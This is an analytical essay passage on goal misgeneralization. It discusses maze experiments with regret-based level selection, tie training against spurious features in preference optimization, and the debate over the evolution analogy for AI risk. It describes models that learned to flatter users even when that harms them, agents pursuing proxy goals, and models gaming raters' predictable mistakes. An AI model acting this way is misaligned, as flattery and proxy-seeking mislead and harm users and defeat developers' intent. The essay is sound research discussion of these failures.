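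The researchers varied $\alpha$ from one level in 100,000 to one in 10, and also tried 0 and 1. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution, failed whenever $\alpha$ was small enough:

| Maze | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training succeeded |
|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | 1% |
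| Keys and chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the mice still did well in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels, they competently went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use, so they had kept their skills but were pursuing the wrong target.

When 1 percent of the levels were exceptions, the mouse learned to favour the corner even though it trained on about 16,000 levels with the cheese placed at random. Each copy of the mouse got a new level every 128 steps, so the 200 million training steps in the first maze covered about 1.6 million levels. The description-length crossover from the previous section implies that enough exceptions should favour the target, but only if training finds the shortest description.

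Results from longer training partly supported that prediction. In the dish maze, mice trained with one distinguishing level in 1,000 gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, training for 1,500 million steps made little difference.

### Why choosing for regret makes rare levels common

*Regret* is the reward that the best policy would earn in a level minus the reward that the current policy earns:

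$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level, $\pi$ is the current policy and $V$ is its expected reward. A mouse that always runs to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't. Regret-based training uses this difference to choose levels:

1. It samples new levels from the ordinary training distribution and runs the current policy on them without learning from the results.
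2. It estimates the regret in each level and stores the levels where regret is highest.
3. It trains the agent on levels from this store and updates their regret.
4. As the agent learns to handle them, their regret falls and other levels replace them.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 new levels have the cheese away from the corner. If the program keeps the ten levels with the highest regret, a mouse that runs to the corner will see the share of these distinguishing levels in its training rise from 1 percent to nearly 100 percent, although in practice the program will also keep some difficult levels with the cheese in the corner. The program makes misleading levels common by design, whereas parasites can make misleading stimuli common in nature because they benefit from the mistakes.

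In the ideal version, an adversary always finds the mixture of levels with the highest regret, and training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. A second theorem guarantees that this policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward on any mixture of levels, whatever the value of $\alpha$. In the numerical example, the proxy policy has a worst-case regret of 0.8, so a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.02$ rules it out. The guarantee holds only if the adversary has access to the distinguishing levels and the reward is correct in them. It also weakens when the agent can't see the whole level.

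Choosing levels with the lowest reward would not work as well. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80 percent of the stored levels in the first maze. No policy can earn reward on these levels, so the mouse learns nothing from them. Regret-based training quickly discards such levels because they have no regret.

### Where regret-based training helped

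The researchers compared two regret-based methods. One only stored and replayed levels, while the other, ACCEL, also made altered copies by moving walls or the mouse's starting point. The researchers also calculated regret in two ways, using either the exact best possible reward, worked out by a program, or the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that level. The second calculation is more realistic because exact solutions are rarely available.

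In the first maze, every combination succeeded when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, even one in 100,000. Overall, replay alone with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods.

In the keys-and-chests maze, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. With only three chests, an agent rarely earns a high reward by chance, so its highest reward so far is a poor guide to what is possible. The estimated regret is then too low, and the program passes over the levels the agent most needs. Making altered copies of levels probably made this worse by filling the store with more of the wrong ones.

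When $\alpha$ was zero, these methods had no distinguishing levels to find or copy. ACCEL succeeded only when the researchers let it move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, so that it could create the distinguishing levels missing from the training distribution. Regret-based training can therefore use very rare distinguishing levels, but only if the training distribution includes them or the method is able to create them.

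### None is different from a few

As with the grass and the cow, more data can't help if no training case separates the proxy from the target. The outcome then depends on the learner's bias, meaning which solution its network and training method reach more readily. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, although nothing in training had made colour more important than shape.

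A similar problem affects *reward models*, networks that learn to score responses so that another model can train on the scores. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a reward model learned to pick the odd one out of five foods. In training, four of the five always came from the same category, such as fruit, so the rule "choose whatever is not a fruit" was always right. On other categories, the model often did no better than chance. A model trained with a second method, which also used unlabelled examples from the new categories, learned the right rule. Extra examples can therefore change which rule a model learns, even when they don't include the correct answers.

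*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) makes the same point about language models rewarded only for their final answers. If sound and flawed reasoning lead to the same answer, the reward can't favour the sound reasoning.

Once there are a few distinguishing cases, whether they dislodge the proxy goal depends on how frequent they are, how much reward the proxy loses in each, and how much training there is. Small losses may partly explain why keys and chests needed so many distinguishing cases. Each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by 0.1 percent, so a 20-step detour to collect a spare key reduced the value of the next chest by only about 2 percent. But small losses can't be the whole explanation, because the first maze also needed about 10 percent distinguishing cases, and a mouse that stayed in the corner there lost the entire reward.

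The learner's bias also matters. In the dish maze, the input normally showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed the dish only once, ordinary training became fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. An easily learned proxy takes more exceptions to dislodge, so no single percentage of distinguishing levels will be enough for every task.

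### Equal answers that look different

Developers often train language models on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. Length, politeness and agreement with the user can correlate with quality in these pairs, so a model may learn to favour them for their own sake. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analysed direct preference optimization, a common method for this training. They proved that, in a simplified model, reliance on such features generally persists even with unlimited data from the same distribution.

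In the simplest case, the proxy feature is unrelated to quality within pairs, but the preferred response has more of it on average. If $m$ is the average difference and $v$ is the average squared difference, the model's weight on the proxy is proportional to $m/v$. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of pairs, so collecting more of them only makes the estimate of the same unwanted weight more precise. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a similar limit in reward models for simulated robots, where standard methods soon stopped improving as the data increased.

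As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding *ties*, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in the proxy. A coin flip decides which one counts as preferred. A tie is a distinguishing case, because a model that confidently favours the longer response, for example, does worse than one that is indifferent. With $t$ ties for every ordinary pair, and an average squared difference of $u$ within ties, their equations imply a weight proportional to

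$$\frac{m}{v + tu}$$

One tie for every ten ordinary pairs reduces the weight by only 9 percent if $u$ equals $v$, but halves it if $u$ is ten times as large as $v$. This approximation holds only while the model's preferences are weak.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) varied the number of ties in a language-model experiment. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on 5,000 pairs of invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and some random variation determined which hotel was better. Seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, tracked quality in 85 percent of hotels and were random in the rest. The researchers then tested the model on hotels whose irrelevant details were either unrelated to quality or reversed, so that better hotels looked worse.

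| Ties added | Share of all training pairs | Accuracy with details reversed | Accuracy with details unrelated to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30.5% | 73.4% |
| 500 at random | 9% | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| 500 selected | 9% | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| 2,000 | 29% | 95.3% | 95.8% |

The last column shows that the model had not merely learned to prefer shabby hotels. The 500 random ties also reduced the typical strength of its preference between equally good hotels by 57 percent, compared with 9 percent in the simplified calculation.

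The selected ties were those on which a model trained without ties had the strongest preference. Since the right response to a tie is indifference, this selection method resembles choosing levels with high regret. It again made a small number of cases much more effective. In practice, the method requires a model that has already learned the proxy and a researcher who knows what the proxy is.

The results were less complete in a second task, where the model had to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones and the safe response usually contained more emojis. With 2,000 ties, accuracy was 75.5 percent when the unsafe response had more emojis and 84.0 percent when the emojis were uninformative, so the model probably still relied on them somewhat. Accuracy on pairs like those in training fell from 96.1 to 92.6 percent, because the emojis had been a useful clue there.

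A larger model, Qwen3-4B, relied on the irrelevant hotel details even more. It scored 12.7 percent on reversed hotels when trained without ties, 27.2 percent with 500 random ties and about 82 percent with all 2,000, although the researchers trained it only once for each condition.

It also mattered when the ties were added. The figures for Llama come from models trained on ties and ordinary pairs together. When the researchers instead trained a model on all 2,000 ties after it had already learned the hotel proxy, it reached 80.2 percent on reversed hotels, compared with 95.3 percent when the two were mixed. Its preferences between equally good hotels were no weaker than before. It may be easier to prevent a proxy than to remove one, though a different training schedule might narrow the gap.

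In these experiments, the researchers inserted the proxies themselves. With real preference data, someone also has to judge whether two responses are equally good. Ties can't make a model better than the judgements used to build them, as noted in a discussion of *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* on the forum LessWrong. If the same false argument impresses both a careful reviewer and a hasty one, pairs that the careful reviewer rates as equal won't teach the model to see through it.

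### Predicting whether a proxy will persist

A developer can first find out which proxy the learner favours by training several agents without any distinguishing cases, then testing them in situations where the plausible proxies lead to different behaviour, as with the permeable wall in CoinRun. If the agents pursue the target anyway, distinguishing cases may matter less. If they pursue a proxy, the developer can run one of them on a sample of the real training cases and compare its reward with the best achievable. The share of cases in which it falls short estimates $\alpha$, and the average shortfall in those cases estimates $L$.

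The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is harder to measure. A rough guide is how far a fully trained agent falls short of the best reward in cases where the proxy and the target agree, since the proxy can't cause that shortfall. If the shortfall is 0.02 and dropping the proxy would gain only 0.008 overall, the proxy could easily persist. Relying on this figure alone would be risky, because training may correct some kinds of error more readily than others. A better test is to train small versions of the agent at several values of $\alpha$, find where the behaviour changes, and check whether longer training or a larger model moves that point. The test cases should include kinds of exceptions that were absent from training, in case the agent has memorised those it saw.

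A sample can also miss rare exceptions. If a developer checks 1,000 training cases and finds no exceptions, exceptions could still make up as much as about 0.3 percent of the training data. A search for high-regret cases might then find some to train on, but if there are none, the developer has to create them.

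## Where the comparison between evolution and training is disputed

Some writers argue that because natural selection left people with desires that only roughly match reproductive success, training will leave AI systems with goals that only roughly match what their developers wanted. This claim is broader than any maze experiment could support, and critics answer that natural selection and training are too different for the conclusion to follow.

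### Squirrels, taste buds and flattery

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins its argument with squirrels, which hoard nuts probably without knowing that this will feed them in winter. To hoard nuts as part of a plan to leave descendants, a squirrel would need a brain that understood winter, eating and mating, and its ancestors had to survive many winters before any such brain existed. An instinct to hoard was much easier to evolve. It is also wasteful, since more than 70 percent of the nuts went unrecovered in the few studies mentioned. Beavers have a similar weakness. They plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore a visible leak if an engineer has made it silent.

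Human taste is the main example. To make people want nutrition itself, selection would have needed genes for a concept of health, genes for knowing how healthy food tastes, and genes linking that knowledge to appetite. Linking taste buds to an existing reward system was far easier. This worked well until people could make food sweeter than anything their ancestors had eaten.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to settle for crude cues too, because it strengthens whatever mechanism most easily makes behaviour more useful straight away. Their evidence is that developers often reinforced language models for flattering users, and the models now seem to have a general impulse to flatter, even when it harms the user. This example is ambiguous because the people rating the answers may have liked flattery. In that case, the models learned exactly what training rewarded, and the crude cue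 came from the ratings rather than from gradient descent.

The essay makes two claims. The first is that training tends to produce a proxy goal when the proxy is easier to reach and works nearly as well as the true goal. The second is that a superintelligent AI with such a goal would cause human extinction as a side effect. Whether a proxy can survive training depends on $\alpha L$, the average reward it loses there. The harm it does later depends on how often it fails in use and what is at stake when it does. A small $\alpha L$ is compatible with anything from a slightly annoying chatbot to a catastrophe, so one can accept the first claim and reject the second.

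### What natural selection acted on

In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope objects that evolution never acted directly on human values. It shaped the learning rules and reward circuits that babies are born with, and each person then acquires values by learning. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he matches the parts of the two systems like this:

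| Role | In people | In networks |
|---|---|---|
| Configures the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies it to the current situation | Activity of neurons | Activations |

Natural selection changes the genome, while gradient descent changes the weights. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) therefore argues that ancestral and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than one model trained in the Stone Age and now operating in a new environment. A child comes to want ice cream because eating it activates reward circuits, and Pope's lesson for developers is not to reward an AI for bad actions. He admits this is hard when the reward comes from another network whose exact behaviour nobody knows.

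Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a theory by the researcher Steven Byrnes that fits Pope's account. Byrnes divides the brain into a subsystem that learns during life and a mostly hardwired one that supplies the rewards. If he is right, natural selection is more like the programmers who choose a reward function than like gradient descent.

That only moves the crude cue into the reward function, where sweetness is now the cue. Fitness itself would be a nearly useless reward, because an animal's descendants may still be born after its death, long after the actions that led to them, whereas food and sex come early and often. Developers have a similar problem, since it may take months to find out whether advice helped someone, but a user can rate it in seconds. The claim that crude cues are used because they are easier to detect therefore still applies to rewards. However,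 developers can replace a bad reward quickly. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, notes that natural selection needs generations to do so, as with a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations.

Pope's objection is also weaker for animals that inherit a response rather than learn it. An adult mayfly has little time to learn what water looks like, so selection probably acted fairly directly on its attraction to polarised light. Pope later wrote that selecting directly on behaviour would be roughly equivalent to gradient descent under certain simplifying assumptions. The comparison with training therefore fits mayflies drawn to asphalt better than people eating ice cream, although popular versions of the argument nearly always use the ice cream example.

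One critic replied to Pope that it doesn't matter which level selection acts on. If many rules fit the training data and most of them fail elsewhere, any search will probably end with a rule that fails, unless it happens to favour rules that work elsewhere too. The CoinRun agents show that gradient descent can produce such a failure without any reward circuits in between. But the reply depends on an assumption about which rules a network is likely to learn, and we can't settle that by counting the possible rules.

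### The missing concept

Pope's other main objection is that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness. Selection can only work on differences. If $z$ is a fully inherited trait and $w$ is fitness, selection changes the average of the trait by

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

where $\bar w$ is average fitness and the covariance measures how far the two vary together. Let $z$ be the strength of someone's desire to spread their genes. If nobody has the idea, $z$ is zero for everyone, so the covariance is zero too, however useful the desire would have been. Pope concludes that evolution had next to no chance of producing people who cared about genetic fitness, so its failure is poor evidence about learners that do have the relevant concept.

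He supports this with a passage from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how trained systems might acquire goals of their own. Early humans could not infer the existence of DNA from anything they saw or felt. A brain that aimed at genetic fitness would therefore have needed an inborn model of DNA and of everything that affects its spread, which would take a very long description. A desire for food needs only a short description because the senses already provide information about food.

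Yudkowsky and Soares say something similar about sugar. Both sides think natural selection used cues because the better concept was unavailable, but they disagree about whether it is also unavailable to a network. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing before they train it to pursue goals, so Pope expects the model to have a concept of human values by then. Humans, by contrast, evolved a taste for sugar long before anyone understood nutrition.

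This objection does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares's second argument, that even a network that understands everything must still learn which goal to pursue. A network that has read about people presumably has the concepts of both "be helpful" and "get rated as helpful", but its training data do not clearly separate the two.

Mistakes by raters make this worse, because each one is a distinguishing case in which the proxy does better than the target. Suppose that raters prefer the worse of two answers 2 percent of the time, and that a model needs 2,000 extra bits to specify when this happens. By the formula for description length, predicting these mistakes saves about 0.14 bits per comparison. After about 14,000 comparisons, a model of the raters gives a shorter total description than a model of helpfulness, and collecting more ratings from the same people only widens the gap. This applies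 only to predictable mistakes, such as favoring confident answers, because no model can learn to predict purely random ones.

Two commenters on Pope's post, Wei Dai and Nora Belrose, disagreed about how easy human values are to learn. Belrose argued that people get frequent feedback during their lives about food, love and revenge, but almost none about genetic fitness, so human values should be much easier to learn than fitness. Dai pointed to people who care about the very distant future, and to values such as doing what is right, which even professional philosophers cannot define precisely. Belrose answered that culture took thousands of years to produce long-range goals, but that an AI could learn them by imitating human thought. That may well be true of imitation, but it does not show that a network trained on ratings would learn a human value rather than a proxy that earns the same ratings.

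### Whether fitness is a fixed target

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI alignment, denies that evolution was optimising people for genetic fitness. In his example, a breeder who likes pale moths lets all the pale ones breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth contributes 100 gametes, every copy of the gene version for paleness leaves 45 copies on average, and every copy of the version for darkness leaves 32.5. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and these numbers, which are the two versions' fitnesses, only measure how strong that selection was.

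In nature, selection can also reverse which trait it favours. While bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote are rare, they kill their rivals. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, and selection starts to remove the trait. A developer, by contrast, can reward the same thing throughout training, so Sotala expects an AI to stick to its objective more reliably than people have stuck to fitness. He also thinks people have changed less than the usual story about contraception suggests. Most still want children and look after them, and foragers kept their families small long before modern contraceptives.

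A commenter objected that reinforcement learning has shifting targets too. When the Go program AlphaGo trains against other versions of itself, a tactic may earn rewards until its opponents learn to counter it. Sotala replied that AlphaGo's reward for winning never changes, whereas the bacteria are like a program rewarded first for winning and later for losing. The commenter answered that a winning position depends on the opponent, just as survival depends on the local hazards. I think the disagreement is partly about how to describe the same facts, since surviving and reproducing is as constant a goal as winning, and making toxin is a tactic whose value can change like that of any other.

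Another commenter recast Sotala's objection as a point about complexity. Selection has always favoured animals that grow long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat, and fitness amounts to one enormous rule of this kind, covering every circumstance. No animal follows the whole rule, because a brain or genome that could hold it would be far too complex. On this view, animals have simple drives because of this limit on complexity, and would have them even if the target had been steadier.

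The target of a single evolved response can also stay the same for a very long time. Gulls have presumably always done better by retrieving eggs than stones, yet they still accept wooden dummies. The reward in CoinRun was always for reaching the coin, yet the agents still learned to run right. A constant objective therefore doesn't affect the claim that proxies arise because they are simpler, when nothing in training separates the proxy from the target. It weakens that claim when some cases distinguish the two, because the effects of those cases add up instead of cancelling out.

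### Differences that change the cost

Pretraining may give a network a representation of the target before anyone trains its goals. This weakens the prediction that training, like evolution, will settle for a proxy, unless pretraining also makes the proxy easier to learn. It might do this when the proxy is a rater's approval, by giving the network that concept too.

Designers can also add cases in which the proxy and the true target call for different responses, either by writing them or by using regret-based training to find them. Nobody exposes gulls to harmful dummies until they learn to avoid them. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years, at two per second, and natural selection corrects none of them during that time. Developers can check and correct a network as often as they like. This ability to intervene is probably the strongest reason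 to expect a better result from training than from evolution, but it helps only with proxies that someone has thought of or a search can find, and only if people can tell which answer is right.

The effect of gradients is more mixed. A mutation changes an organism more or less at random, and selection then acts on the whole organism, good and bad traits together. Gradient descent calculates a separate correction for every weight. If we changed all $d$ weights by small random amounts, the component of that step along the gradient would typically be about $1/\sqrt d$ of the step's length. With a million weights, a random step would change the loss by about a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same size, and half the time it would increase the loss.

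Gradient descent can build a detector from many tiny adjustments that mutation would hardly ever produce together. This gives less reason to expect a network to lack a finer detector because the right variation never arose. But gradient starvation, in which an easy feature slows the learning of harder ones, makes it more likely that the network will lack one.

Yudkowsky has suggested that natural selection had an advantage over gradient descent, because a genome holds so little information that it forces simpler solutions. Pope sees no reason to expect either method to find simpler solutions than the other, and points out that gradient descent already has a strong simplicity bias. The digit-and-photograph experiments support his claim about the bias. But the bias is not very reassuring, since it favours the proxy whenever the proxy is simpler than the true target.

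### One theory for brains, ecosystems and AI

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a debate about whether all these cases have the same cause. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) opens the debate with an example from colonial Hanoi, where French officials in 1902 paid a bounty for each rat tail and people began to breed rats for their tails. In the paper's terms, a *regulator* (the officials) has a goal (fewer rats) and rewards or selects *agents* (the residents) by a proxy (tails). Peahens choosing mates, the brain's dopamine system and the training of an AI fit the same description.

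John and colleagues argue that regulators can hardly avoid proxies, because they often cannot observe the goal directly or foresee every consequence of an action, and they need a single scale on which to rank their options. The proxy then tends to drift from the goal if agents gain by raising it and can do so in ways that do not serve the goal. A regulator may still do well to keep a poor proxy when better information is hard to obtain, which restates the cost-benefit account.

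Their theory also predicts that a proxy should drift less from its target when the regulators themselves are under selection. A firm that rewards its staff for the wrong thing may go bankrupt, and a female that chooses mates badly leaves fewer descendants. Competition among AI developers might similarly limit failures that customers notice, but it would do little about failures that stay hidden.

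The theory fits some cases better than others. Newborn opossums race to their mother's teats, and one observer counted 18 of them competing for 13. Selection has given marsupial newborns very strong forearms, which help them win whether or not they are otherwise healthy. Cuckoo eggs have changed under similar pressure. Beer bottles are not under selection to attract beetles, so the beetle's mistake can be explained without such pressure. Among AI systems, the theory fits a model that learns to score well on a faulty reward model. It fits CoinRun less well, because the reward there was correct and the proxy arose inside the agent. John and colleagues accept that nobody has rigorously tested their central hypothesis, that proxies fail more often in more complex systems.

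In one of the twenty commentaries that followed, the biologist Peter Nonacs argued that a peahen who picks a showy male is not making a mistake, because her sons will be showy and attract mates. John and colleagues replied that a proxy fails only relative to a particular goal, and that no goal is the correct one for every purpose. Aspartame, for example, binds to the receptor for sweetness but supplies hardly any energy, which is a failure if the receptor's function is to detect energy but is what a dieter wants. People who use contraception likewise fail only by a standard that nobody set, whereas an AI's developers do have a goal that it can fail to meet.

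### How much harm a proxy goal would do

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth examines when maximising a proxy does harm. In his model, true value depends on several features of the world, and the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. Under these assumptions, maximising the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level.

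Maximising a proxy does not always reduce true value. In Neth's example, true value is happiness plus beauty, $x + y$, and the proxy is happiness alone. Resources are limited by $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and neither feature can fall below zero. Maximising happiness leads to about $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$. A world that started with 3 of each falls from a value of 6 to 4.25, while a world that started with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25. If beauty could fall as low as −10, both worlds would end at about −5.7. The damage depends on the starting point and on how far the neglected features can fall, and neither can be inferred from the proxy being easy to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares count human survival among the neglected features.

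The model also assumes that something pushes the proxy as far as resources allow. A squirrel with an instinct to hoard does not try to fill the forest with nuts. Pope argues that language models are similar, in that they predict text without wanting to or looking for ways to make the text more predictable. A critic of Sotala made the opposing case that abstract drives are less predictable than instincts. Curiosity and the fear of death are very old, the critic argued, yet within a short time they led people to eradicate smallpox, which nobody could have foreseen from earlier human behaviour. The danger claim therefore depends heavily on whether an AI's proxy is a habit or a goal it plans for.

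*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues against the danger claim on the grounds that human intelligence has been an enormous success as measured by fitness, and that there are no ruins left by earlier species that became intelligent and then stopped reproducing. This is evidence against the idea that proxies always fail badly, but it comes from a single species, and we would not be here to discuss it if our ancestors had died out this way. Dai added that evolution could continue despite failures because it had millions or billions of attempts, hardly any of which could have caused a global catastrophe.

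Some people who argue that AI is dangerous also claim that it will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did, and that its good behaviour will not keep up. Pope attributes the human jump to culture, which allowed each generation to keep some of what the previous one had learned. He estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. Developers do not throw away nearly all of a network's learning, so he sees no reason to cite evolution when forecasting AI. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from similar cases. One reply to Mowshowitz was that we can learn nothing about one case from another with different causes, however alike they look. That principle is sound, but applying it requires knowing the causes, and we understand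 them much better for a mouse that runs to the corner of a maze than for an AI more capable than any yet built.
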